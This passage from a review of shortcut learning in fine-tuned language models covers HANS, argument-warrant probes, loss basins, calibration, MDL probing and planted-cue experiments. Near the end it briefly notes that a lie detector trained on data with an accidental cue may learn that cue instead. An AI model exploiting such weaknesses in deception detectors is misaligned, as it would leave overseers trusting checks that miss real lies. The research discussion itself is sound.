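A challenge set can also reuse the original examples and reverse their answers. Niven and Kao (2019) did this in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* for a task where a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses between two warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the choice meaningless and support the opposite claim.

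The larger BERT scored 77% on the test set in the best of 20 runs, just under the 80% average of people without training in the task. The median was 71%, and five runs failed to train, a common problem with small datasets (this one has 1,210 training examples). Niven and Kao found the 77% score suspicious because the task requires knowledge about monopolies and search engines that nobody had given the model.

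Some words tend to appear in the correct warrant, and the strongest of these cues is "not". In 64% of the examples, only one of the two warrants contains it, and choosing that warrant gives the right answer 61% of the time. In the test set, however, the same rule is right only 52% of the time, so "not" alone explains almost none of BERT's score. Other cues include "is", "do", "are" and word pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler models did, and seemed to have learned when other cues were more useful.

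When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, its best run reached 71% accuracy. Adding the reasons raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues account for all of the 77% BERT reached on the full input. That conclusion is uncertain because the best scores from separate sets of runs need not add up. Partial-input scores also show only how well a model could do using cues, which doesn't establish that the model given the full input relied on them.

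The mirrored test set is much better evidence. For every example, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant marked as correct. For example, when the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of warrants appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%.

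BERT, trained on the original examples, had a median accuracy of 50.5% on this set and reached 53% in its best run. If its accuracy on the original half stayed near 71%, its accuracy on the negated half must have been about 30%. That would mean it usually chose the same warrant whether the claim was that Google is a harmful monopoly or that it isn't.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their test supports a strong conclusion better than HANS does, because the mirrored examples have the same topics, vocabulary and format as the training data. But the objection about missing examples applies here too. A model could do fairly well on the original training set without using the claims, so training on it did little to teach BERT their role in the argument.

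### A hundred runs of the same recipe

The first HANS scores came from a single fine-tuned BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained model on MNLI for three epochs each. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
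|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | **5%** | 28% | **55%** |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On MNLI, pairs of the 100 models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average, and all 100 labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly. However, their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

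In the first HANS study, BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap, one standard deviation below the mean of these runs. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, where the mean was 19%. Someone who tested only that model might have concluded that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI never teaches it to use the difference between subject and object.

Other failures occurred in every run. No run scored above 14% on the subsequence pairs, or above 4% on passive pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". The training data or the pretrained weights seem to have led every run to these failures, but not to have determined how each run did on lexical overlap.

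### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that the loss surface has many local minima that fit MNLI equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested a version of this idea on the same models. They took the five models with the highest scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and the five with the lowest. For two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they computed the MNLI loss *L* at points along the straight line between them:

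θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α from 0 to 1

The loss did not rise along the path between two high-scoring models or between two low-scoring ones. Between a high-scoring and a low-scoring model, it rose and peaked in the middle. The two kinds of model lay in separate basins, although they had started from the same pretrained weights and had almost the same MNLI accuracy.

To group models without using their HANS scores, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure of distance. The height of a barrier between two models is the most that the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the ends:

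*BH*(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [*L*(θ(α)) − α*L*(θ_A) − (1 − α)*L*(θ_B)]

Measuring the barrier only between the ends of the line can miss a rise in loss partway along it. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.45, 0.40, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.45, there is no barrier between the ends, but there is a barrier of 0.05 between the second and fourth points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any segment of the line, which they called the *convexity gap*.

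When they clustered the models by this gap, a model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its lexical overlap score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. So basin width, which Hao and colleagues linked to better generalisation, was a poor predictor here of whether a model relied on overlap.

Models in the smaller cluster behaved as if word order hardly mattered. Those in the larger cluster, which Juneja and colleagues call "generalising", did use grammatical structure but tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, so they had partly replaced one shortcut with another.

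Longer training usually did not move a model to the other basin. On QQP, the question-pair dataset, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better cluster during fine-tuning, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. Juneja and colleagues suggest that researchers could use a model's position early in training to predict which heuristic it will end up with.

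*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping the 100 models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to grouping them by basin. Juneja and colleagues' own account is more cautious. They found that the relationship was gradual, with models near the boundary behaving a little like those on the other side, and that cluster membership explained only some of the spread in scores.

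Both kinds of model came from the same three-epoch recipe, so fast convergence doesn't show which rule a model has learned.

### Choosing a model by validation accuracy

Practitioners usually choose among several fine-tuning runs by keeping the one with the highest validation accuracy. The 100 MNLI models differ by at most 1.2 points on this measure. With 9,815 examples and accuracy around 84%, the standard error of one score is about 0.4 points, so much of the ranking is probably noise.

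*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured how well selecting runs by validation score works even when the test data come from the same distribution. It fine-tuned the smaller and larger BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, the paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that the models' true accuracy had one of only 0.21, so most of the apparent difference between runs came from which examples happened to be in the test set.

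Fine-tuning the larger BERT sometimes fails on small datasets. For this model, the estimated variation in true accuracy was 2.08 points, and validation scores predicted test scores better. Validation accuracy is much more useful for rejecting failed runs than for ranking successful ones.

MNLI accuracy may still contain a little information about shortcuts, since Juneja and colleagues found that its distribution differed significantly between their two clusters. But a developer who cares about word order would do far better to test for it directly, using one challenge set to choose the model and another for the final evaluation. Even then, the developer can only choose among the models that training produces. The best of the 100 runs scored 55% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, barely above chance.

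### HANS and CivilComments in 2026

More recent baselines show that a better pretrained encoder can reduce reliance on one shortcut but not another. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with standard training, using three random seeds for each model. They tested the models on HANS after training on MNLI, and separately on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments.

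CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, each labeled as toxic or not and annotated for mentions of eight identity groups, including men and women. Mentions of some groups are more common in toxic comments, so a mention can serve as a cue for toxicity. That cue gives the wrong answer for a comment like "As a woman, I agree with the mayor," which mentions a group but isn't toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava computed accuracy for each of the 16 combinations of toxicity label and identity group and reported the lowest.

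| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, overall accuracy | about 52% | 74% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 59% | 56% |

A model that always predicts entailment gets 50% on HANS, so the scores look better than they are. If both models got every entailed pair right, BERT got only about 5% of the others right and RoBERTa about 49%. RoBERTa does much better, but it may still fail on around half of the pairs where overlap is misleading. Methods that correct for cues during training raise both models' scores further.

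On CivilComments, BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, more than 33 points above its accuracy on the worst group. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was three points lower than BERT's. With only three runs per model, it is safer to conclude that RoBERTa did not improve worst-group accuracy than that it reduced it.

Ravuru and Srivastava explain the result by saying that stronger pretraining overcomes the overlap heuristics but does not separate identity from toxicity. This may be because the two tasks require different things from the encoder. To reject "The lawyer visited the doctors", a model has to distinguish who visited whom. RoBERTa was pretrained for longer than BERT, so it had more opportunity to learn sentence structure. It may also need fewer counterexamples, since Tu and colleagues argued in 2020 that pretrained models are robust because they generalise from minority examples.

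For toxicity, the cue itself depends on word meaning, so a better encoder might detect both insults and mentions of religion, race or gender more reliably. In terms of the two-feature example, more pretraining could enlarge the core feature on HANS but both features on CivilComments. Web text may also contain much of the same association between certain groups and hostile language, in which case the model would learn the cue before fine-tuning. Measuring the extractability of both features in both encoders could test these conjectures.

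A low worst-group score can have other causes too. If toxic comments are a minority, a classifier may predict toxicity too rarely and miss many toxic comments about every group, whether or not it uses the identity words. The minimum over 16 groups doesn't distinguish these misses from false alarms on harmless comments.

Ravuru and Srivastava provide more direct evidence that models rely on suspected cues. They used a language model to remove these cues from comments without changing the correct label, and the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa shifted. Six of the ten cues contained identity terms. The edits often removed several cues at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of each cue.

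### Predictions from clinical notes

Errors of this kind could harm people when models make diagnoses from medical records. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested whether a patient's stated gender affects predictions that should depend on the clinical evidence. The tests used hospital discharge summaries annotated for 16 diseases, with 243 to 598 documents per disease. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general language model, answered from a prompt without fine-tuning on the task.

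Sakib and colleagues ran the model twice on each document, changing one gender word between runs and keeping the clinical evidence the same. The prediction changed in 53.5% of cases for hypertension, 35.1% for diabetes, and 9.7% for the disease with the lowest rate. They count every change as an error, since the evidence in the document alone determines the right answer.

This test avoids an important weakness of HANS. The model was given the same medical document both times, so unfamiliar sentences or missing training examples can't explain why its answer changed. But some of the changes may reflect general instability, since a small language model's answer can depend on many details of a prompt. Comparing these rates with the rates for an equally minor change unrelated to gender would show how much of the effect is specific to the cue.

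The result doesn't help explain fast convergence, because the test involved no fine-tuning. It does show that a model can already rely on an irrelevant cue because of its earlier training. Someone who fine-tuned such a model on perfectly balanced medical records might therefore still have to remove an association that those records never contained.

### Calibration and shortcuts

Developers often use a classifier's confidence to decide which predictions a person should check. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of its predictions with 90% confidence are right, and so on for other levels. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin *B*:

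ECE = Σ (|*B*|/*n*) × |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

A classifier can rely entirely on a shortcut and still have an ECE of zero. In the two-feature example, the cue agrees with the label on 90% of examples. The output of a classifier that uses only this cue settles at ±2.20, which the logistic function turns into 90% confidence. The classifier is also right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on data drawn in the same way. On the counterexamples, it is still 90% confident but gets all of them wrong.

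In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz looked for this combination in real models. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and three other pretrained models on eight classification tasks for up to three epochs. For each prediction, they found the three words with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to the output. They counted the prediction as "shortcut-cued" if these words ranked in the top 5% by local mutual information with the predicted label.

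On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, BERT had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.01, but 97% of its predictions were shortcut-cued. The other four models had the same ECE, and 92% to 96% of their predictions were shortcut-cued. Bihani and Rayz conclude that good calibration is not evidence of reliable decision rules.

The conclusion follows from the definition of calibration, but the measure probably overstates the amount of shortcut learning. It counts any word that strongly predicts the label, including "awesome" in a favourable review and, on AG News, words like "President" and "Minister" in stories about world affairs. Bihani and Rayz accept that such words can be genuine cues, though they give examples where the words led to the wrong topic. A sensible reader would also use such words, so 97% can't be the share of predictions made for bad reasons.

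They also report that better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts. This pattern is much less clear across tasks. On TREC, a question-classification dataset, 97% of BERT's predictions were again shortcut-cued, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39.

The calibration figures for some of the two-label tasks are also hard to interpret. On SST-2, BERT's reported ECE is 0.44 and its F1 score works out at about 0.92. A two-label classifier always gives its chosen label a probability of at least 50%, so these figures would mean that BERT's confidence was barely above 50% while it was right about nine times out of ten, which would be very unusual for a fine-tuned model. Measuring confidence as the probability of the positive label, even when the model predicts the negative one, would produce a similar ECE.

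## Experiments with planted cues

Nobody knows every cue in MNLI, and researchers can't change how often a cue agrees with the label without also changing other properties of the data. Planting a cue avoids both problems. Researchers insert something irrelevant into the training texts, choose how often it agrees with the label, fine-tune a model, and test it on texts where the cue is missing or points to the wrong label.

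Removing a cue and reversing it test different things. Suppose "honestly" appears in most of the favourable reviews in a training set. If accuracy falls to chance on test reviews without the word, the model has learned nothing else of use. If accuracy barely falls, the model can manage without the word but might still rely on it when it is present. Adding "honestly" to unfavourable reviews makes the cue conflict with the core feature, and the predictions show which has more influence.

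### Counting bits instead of mistakes

Planted cues let researchers test whether extractability predicts which feature a model will use. Extractability can be measured by the accuracy of a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a feature from the model's vectors, but features with similar probe accuracy can differ greatly in extractability. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a pretrained network slightly older than BERT. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it, which the probes could do only by memorising the tags. With vectors from ELMo's middle layer, the probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones.

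Their alternative is *minimum description length* (MDL), which counts how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Call the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. If they share a classifier that gives the right label a probability *p*, Alice needs −log₂ *p* bits to send that label. A confident, correct prediction makes the label almost free, and a coin flip between two labels costs one bit. Bob doesn't start with a trained classifier, though, so the count has to include the cost of learning one. The *online code* does this in steps:

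1. Alice sends a first block of labels without any classifier, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train a classifier on that block, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical copies.
3. Alice sends the next block using the classifier's predictions.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has every label.

If the first block has *t*₁ labels and *p*ᵢ is the classifier after block *i*, the total is

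*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1)

The table shows this calculation for two invented features, an easy cue and a harder core feature, with two labels each. For simplicity, the example assumes that the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Labels | Cue: probability of right label | Cue: bits | Core feature: probability of right label | Core feature: bits |
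|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Total | 800 | | **116** | | **295** |

The core feature takes two and a half times as many bits as the other because its classifier needed more examples to learn it. Final accuracy would miss this difference, since the two classifiers are equally good by the last block. MDL is closely related to the area under a learning curve plotted against the number of training examples. In the ELMo experiment, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy. Voita and Titov also tried a version that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it led to the same conclusions.

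### Extractability and evidence

Results from probes and challenge sets seemed to conflict. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT failed on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that whether a model relies on a cue or on the intended feature depends on how easy each is to extract and on how much evidence against the cue the training data contain.

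One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence containing "ever" is grammatical. The core feature is whether "ever" falls within the scope of a negation or something similar, as grammar requires. The cue is the presence of "no" or "not" anywhere in the sentence.

| Core feature | Cue | Sentence | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "No student who was wrong ever resigned." | Yes |
| No | No | "The student who was wrong ever resigned." | No |
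| No | Yes | "The student who was not wrong ever resigned." | No |

A training set made up only of sentences like the first two fits both rules. The third sentence is a counterexample, and Lovering and colleagues defined *evidence* as the share of such counterexamples in the training data. They defined *relative extractability* as

MDL(cue) / MDL(core feature)

A ratio above 1 means the core feature is the easier of the two. In the invented example above, the ratio is 116/295, or 0.39.

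They first tested the idea without pretraining, using a small recurrent network and sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. They started with 200,000 training sequences that had either both features or neither, then replaced between 0% and 50% of them with counterexamples.

| Core feature | MDL of core feature (kilobits) | MDL of cue (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
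|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | about 1.3 |
| Starts with the same number twice | 176 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Has the same number twice in a row | 242 | 0.37 | about 0.001 |
| First and last numbers match | 398 | 0.37 | about 0.001 |

When the core feature was the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When it was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept following the cue even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The higher MDL values are better for ranking features than for measuring distances between them. Two of the features have values above 200 kilobits, which is enough to send all 200,000 labels without a classifier, because the early classifiers overfitted and assigned high probability to wrong labels.

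Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 on 20 datasets of English sentences generated from templates. The tasks covered agreement between subject and verb, words like "ever", and sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". The cues included sentence length, tense and particular words. Each dataset began with 2,000 sentences that had both the target feature and the cue, or neither. For each dataset, they found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99.

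The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required rate of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the cue, T5 learned it even with no counterexamples, although the cue predicted every label in the training set just as well.

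These cases show that a model can converge quickly on an ambiguous dataset and still learn the intended rule. But a model may ignore a core feature that it could easily have learned alone. BERT and T5 scored above 99% on every core feature when they learned it in isolation. Lovering and colleagues therefore suggest that a representation encodes a feature well enough only if the feature is as available as surface features such as the identity of a word.

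They caution that they haven't shown that extractability *causes* a model to use a feature. Something else about a feature, such as how many words it involves, could affect both. To test this, they propose training a model on another task, such as parsing, to make a grammatical feature more extractable, then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

Two details of the method also affect what the correlations mean. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's weights fixed, but Lovering and colleagues trained all of the model's weights when they measured MDL, so their measure reflects how quickly the model can be fine-tuned to detect a feature. That isn't quite the same as how easily a simple classifier can read the feature from the original vectors. On the English data, they also measured the core feature's MDL by training a classifier to separate counterexamples from sentences with both features.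 A model has to make the same distinction when it learns from counterexamples, so some correlation was almost certain to appear. This can't explain the whole result, because the core feature's MDL alone had a correlation of only 0.44 with the rate that BERT needed, and comparing it with the cue made the prediction much stronger.

This account fits BERT's behaviour on HANS. Working out who visited whom is probably harder for BERT than noticing that two sentences share all their words. Counterexamples to the overlap heuristic make up only 0.07% of MNLI, which is below the lowest nonzero rate in these experiments, 0.1%.

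### Pretraining and the preference for grammar

If extractability comes from pretraining, a model with more pretraining should need less evidence. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on one million to one billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words.

The researchers built 20 classification tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained "the", and no negative sentence had either property. A model could fit the training data perfectly by learning either rule. In the test sentences, the two rules gave different labels. The researchers also used new sentence templates for the test, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising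 the old ones.

Their *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the grammatical rule's labels. A score of 1 means the model always followed grammar, −1 means it always followed the surface feature, and 0 means it had no consistent preference. They also repeated each task with 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data replaced by sentences that only the grammatical rule labels correctly. In all, they did 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

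| Words of pretraining text | Preference with no counterexamples | Counterexamples needed before grammar begins to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | More than 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Mixed, often grammar | Often none |

All the models could usually learn a feature when it was the only one to learn, except that those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words handled two grammatical features badly. Warstadt and colleagues left those failures out of the comparison. They conclude that a model learns to represent grammar fairly early in pretraining but needs far more text before it *prefers* grammar.

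What looks like a separate preference could just be greater extractability as measured by MDL, which would be a simpler explanation. A model passes the single-feature test if it learns the feature well enough by the end of fine-tuning, however many examples it needs. Extra pretraining might therefore keep making grammar easier to extract long after the test scores stop rising. The study measured accuracy and not MDL, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

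The type of cue also mattered. Most of the models ignored sentence length, even with no counterexamples, but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base usually chose the grammatical rule over the presence of "the".

These results don't show where between one and 30 billion words the change happens. There was only one RoBERTa-base model, and its training text included news and web pages, while the smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, which is within that range. This is at least compatible with RoBERTa scoring higher than BERT on HANS, which also requires a model to rely on sentence structure over a surface cue.

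*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) shows that one general measure of how much a model learned in pretraining can fail to predict how well it handles out-of-distribution data. Li trained small language models on two artificial datasets. The first had elaborate background patterns, but the pattern relevant to the later task appeared in only 10% of its sequences. The second had simpler backgrounds, and the relevant pattern appeared in 95%. A score based on pretraining loss ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but in two of them, a probe tested on sequences with altered backgrounds did better with the model trained on the second.

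Li chose the datasets to produce this conflict, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. It also doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured how extractable the particular competing features were. But it is a reason not to assume that a model with a lower pretraining loss will rely less on cues.

### Cues of style and topic

A single planted word is an unusually obvious cue. Zhou and colleagues, whose "honestly" experiment with BERT appears in the introduction, built a benchmark with seven kinds of cue in three classes:

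- **Occurrence:** the word "honestly", any of 15 similar phrases, or an opening sentence that names a country instead of a city.
- **Style:** formal or casual language, or an imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights rewrote the texts.
- **Concept:** in reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth, the presence of a passage about its aroma, or an aroma passage whose rating matches the label.

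They fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models, then tested each one with the cue's pattern intact and then reversed. The table shows how many points macro F1 (the average of the labels' F1 scores) fell on the four-emotion task.

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| Similar phrases | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Country or city | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
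| Formal or casual | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |

The Llama models relied heavily on style but made almost no use of the country and city names. BERT relied on both. The test set used names that never appeared in fine-tuning, so BERT had learned the categories and not just a list of places. Presumably it could do this because pretraining had already taught it which names refer to countries.

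Larger models weren't always more robust. On the beer reviews with matching aroma ratings, reversing the pattern lowered Llama 2 7B's performance by only 2.5 points but lowered the newer Llama 3 8B's by 22.6. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may also notice subtle cues more easily. Extractability predicts this too, since better pretraining could make shortcut features easier to extract as well as core ones.

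Some of the comparisons between models are hard to interpret. On the Yelp reviews with "honestly", Llama 2 7B scored 51 with the pattern intact, well below BERT's 63, and dropped only 4 points when the pattern was reversed. That small drop isn't clear evidence of robustness, because a model that fits the training data less well has a score with less room to fall. Llama 2 13B fell by 56 points on the same task, but the drop wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that its scores varied widely between runs.

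The benchmark also includes methods designed to resist cues, but none resisted all seven kinds. One of them, A2R, first selects the sentences to base its prediction on. Its performance on Yelp barely dropped when the country and city pattern reversed, probably because it could skip the one planted sentence. When the cue was a style that ran through the whole review, its performance dropped more than BERT's.

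The way an experimenter weakens a cue also matters. At full strength, "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star Yelp reviews, all of the five-star ones, and 25%, 50% and 75% of those in between. To weaken the cue, Zhou and colleagues multiplied all five rates by the same factor. If the ratings are equally common, a review with "honestly" has a 40% chance of having five stars whatever the factor is. But the chance that a review without the word has five stars rises from zero at full strength to about 7% with a factor of 0.8. BERT's average attribution from "honestly" to the five-star label still fell from 1.58 to 0.53. So BERT's response to the word depended on more than how well its presence predicts the label.

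### Classifiers that model the whole text

BERT with an output layer is a *discriminative* classifier, which learns the probability of each label given the text, *P*(*y*|*x*). A *generative* classifier learns how probable the text is under each label and chooses the label that maximises *P*(*x*|*y*)*P*(*y*). In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) report experiments with text suggesting that generative classifiers are more prone to shortcuts than discriminative ones. They note that several recent papers, mostly about images, had claimed the opposite.

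Researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite sentences from film reviews in either young people's internet slang or Shakespearean English. In the most lopsided training set, 90% of the favourable sentences were in slang and 90% of the unfavourable ones were in Shakespearean English. They then fine-tuned BERT as a discriminative classifier and GPT-2 as a generative one. GPT-2 learned to generate reviews from a label, and it classified a new review by comparing the review's probability given each label.

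At this 90/10 split, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT, while overall accuracy was about 90% for both. These figures can't all come from a test set in which the groups are equally common, because one group at zero would limit overall accuracy to 75%. If the overall figure comes from data with the training pattern, GPT-2's accuracy was the same as that of a classifier that used only style.

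A generative classifier may rely on style because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in the review. In a Shakespearean review, almost every word carries some information about style, but only a few carry sentiment. A discriminative classifier can give style words little weight if they don't help predict the label.

BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pretraining, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the classification method. To isolate it, Kasa and colleagues trained two small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data with one core feature, one cue that matched the label in 90% of examples, and some noise. The discriminative network mostly followed the core feature. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy, which fell almost to chance as they added noise features.

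The comparison may still put the generative network at a disadvantage. Because the cue is wrong 10% of the time, the cue's values under each label form two separate clusters. The generative network models each feature with a single bell curve, which can't fit two clusters. A more flexible network might do better.

On the toxicity dataset CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues did much better than with the purely generative method by putting the label after the comment instead of before it. GPT-2 still learned to predict every word, but it classified a comment by predicting only the label at the end. With this setup, the two larger models trained from scratch reached worst-group accuracies of 53% and 54%, while the smallest purely generative model scored 0%. This suggests that scoring the whole text at test time causes more of the problem than training a model to predict text.

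### Geometry as a warning sign

Researchers want to know whether a cue is doing harm without building a special test set. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes a geometric measure and tests it on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which have about a billion weights each.

Singh planted two cues in film reviews. The first was letter case, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second was a prefix, either "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" depending on the review's label. Singh also strengthened a third cue, word overlap in MNLI, by selecting training pairs in which high overlap coincided with entailment.

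| Training data with the cue at 99% | Llama, cue intact and then removed or balanced | Gemma, cue intact and then removed or balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | about 100% → 49.0% | about 99% → 60.2% |
| Word overlap | 95.8% → 81.1% | 93.7% → 82.3% |

On the balanced test set, overlap does not predict the label, so a model that used only overlap would score 50%. Both models scored above 80%, although only about 100 of their 10,000 training pairs were counterexamples. They had evidently learned something besides overlap, whether a core feature or other cues such as negation.

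The collapse with capitals occurred because the film reviews in this dataset are already in lower case, an explanation Singh doesn't discuss. Leaving the test reviews unaltered therefore gives every one the "favourable" form of the cue instead of removing it. A model that has learned the cue calls them all favourable, which gives about 50% accuracy. Deleting the speaker labels leaves no cue behind, and accuracy fell less there.

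The proposed measure is *correlation-dependent representational entanglement* (CDRE). Singh fitted two linear probes to the vectors in each layer, one for the task label and one for the cue. Each probe has a list of weights that defines a direction, *w*_task or *w*_cue, and CDRE is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

CDRE = |*w*_task · *w*_cue| / (‖*w*_task‖ ‖*w*_cue‖)

A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie on the same line. The idea is that a model can encode a cue harmlessly as long as the cue's direction stays separate from the one used for the task. Singh reports high CDRE with capitals and low CDRE with speaker labels, even though probes could detect both cues almost perfectly.

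Singh also added a penalty on this alignment to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1. With capitals as the cue, accuracy without the cue's help rose from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. With overlap, it rose from 80.2% to 90.2% for Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% for Gemma. With speaker labels, the penalty made no real difference.

These results need independent replication before anyone relies on them. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence across two models and two tasks. The charts that should show the variation between random seeds label the extra curves "illustrative", so they may not be measurements. In the Llama charts, CDRE is roughly 0.1 to 0.15 with both overlap and speaker labels, although the penalty reportedly helped only with overlap. If those values are right, a developer couldn't have used CDRE to decide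 when to apply the penalty.

### Ranking features by strength

Experiments in 2026 tested whether each feature has a fixed strength, like a chess player's rating, by comparing 663 pairs drawn from 37 features on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. In one pair, every training text was either Spanish code or English prose, so language and type of text predicted the label equally well. The fine-tuned model then classified Spanish prose and English code by language.

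Let *D*(A, B) be the average margin, in log-odds, by which a classifier follows feature A over feature B when they disagree. The experimenters looked for one number *s* per feature such that

*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B

Strengths estimated without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 92% of the time for fine-tuned models and 97% for linear probes on the original vectors. Language was among the strongest features. Whether a text contained lies was among the weakest, so a lie detector trained on data with an accidental cue may learn the cue instead.

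For probes, simple algebra explains why such a ranking exists. Suppose feature A shifts a text's vector by *u*/2 in one direction or the other, and feature B shifts it by *v*/2. In training the two always agree, so the averages of the two classes differ by *u* + *v*, and a simple probe uses that as its direction. On a text where A is positive and B negative, the probe's output is

½(*u* − *v*) · (*u* + *v*) = ½(‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖²)

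The probe follows whichever feature moves the vectors further. Size enters as a square, as it does in the two-feature example of gradient descent.

This explanation worked much less well for fine-tuned models. Their ranking of the features correlated at only 0.63 with the ranking from probes, and they responded much more strongly to small marks such as a single planted string. A probe on frozen vectors is therefore an imperfect guide to what a model will learn in fine-tuning, which supports Lovering and colleagues' decision to train all the weights when measuring MDL. The findings are preliminary because AI agents wrote and ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail.

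### From planted cues to natural ones

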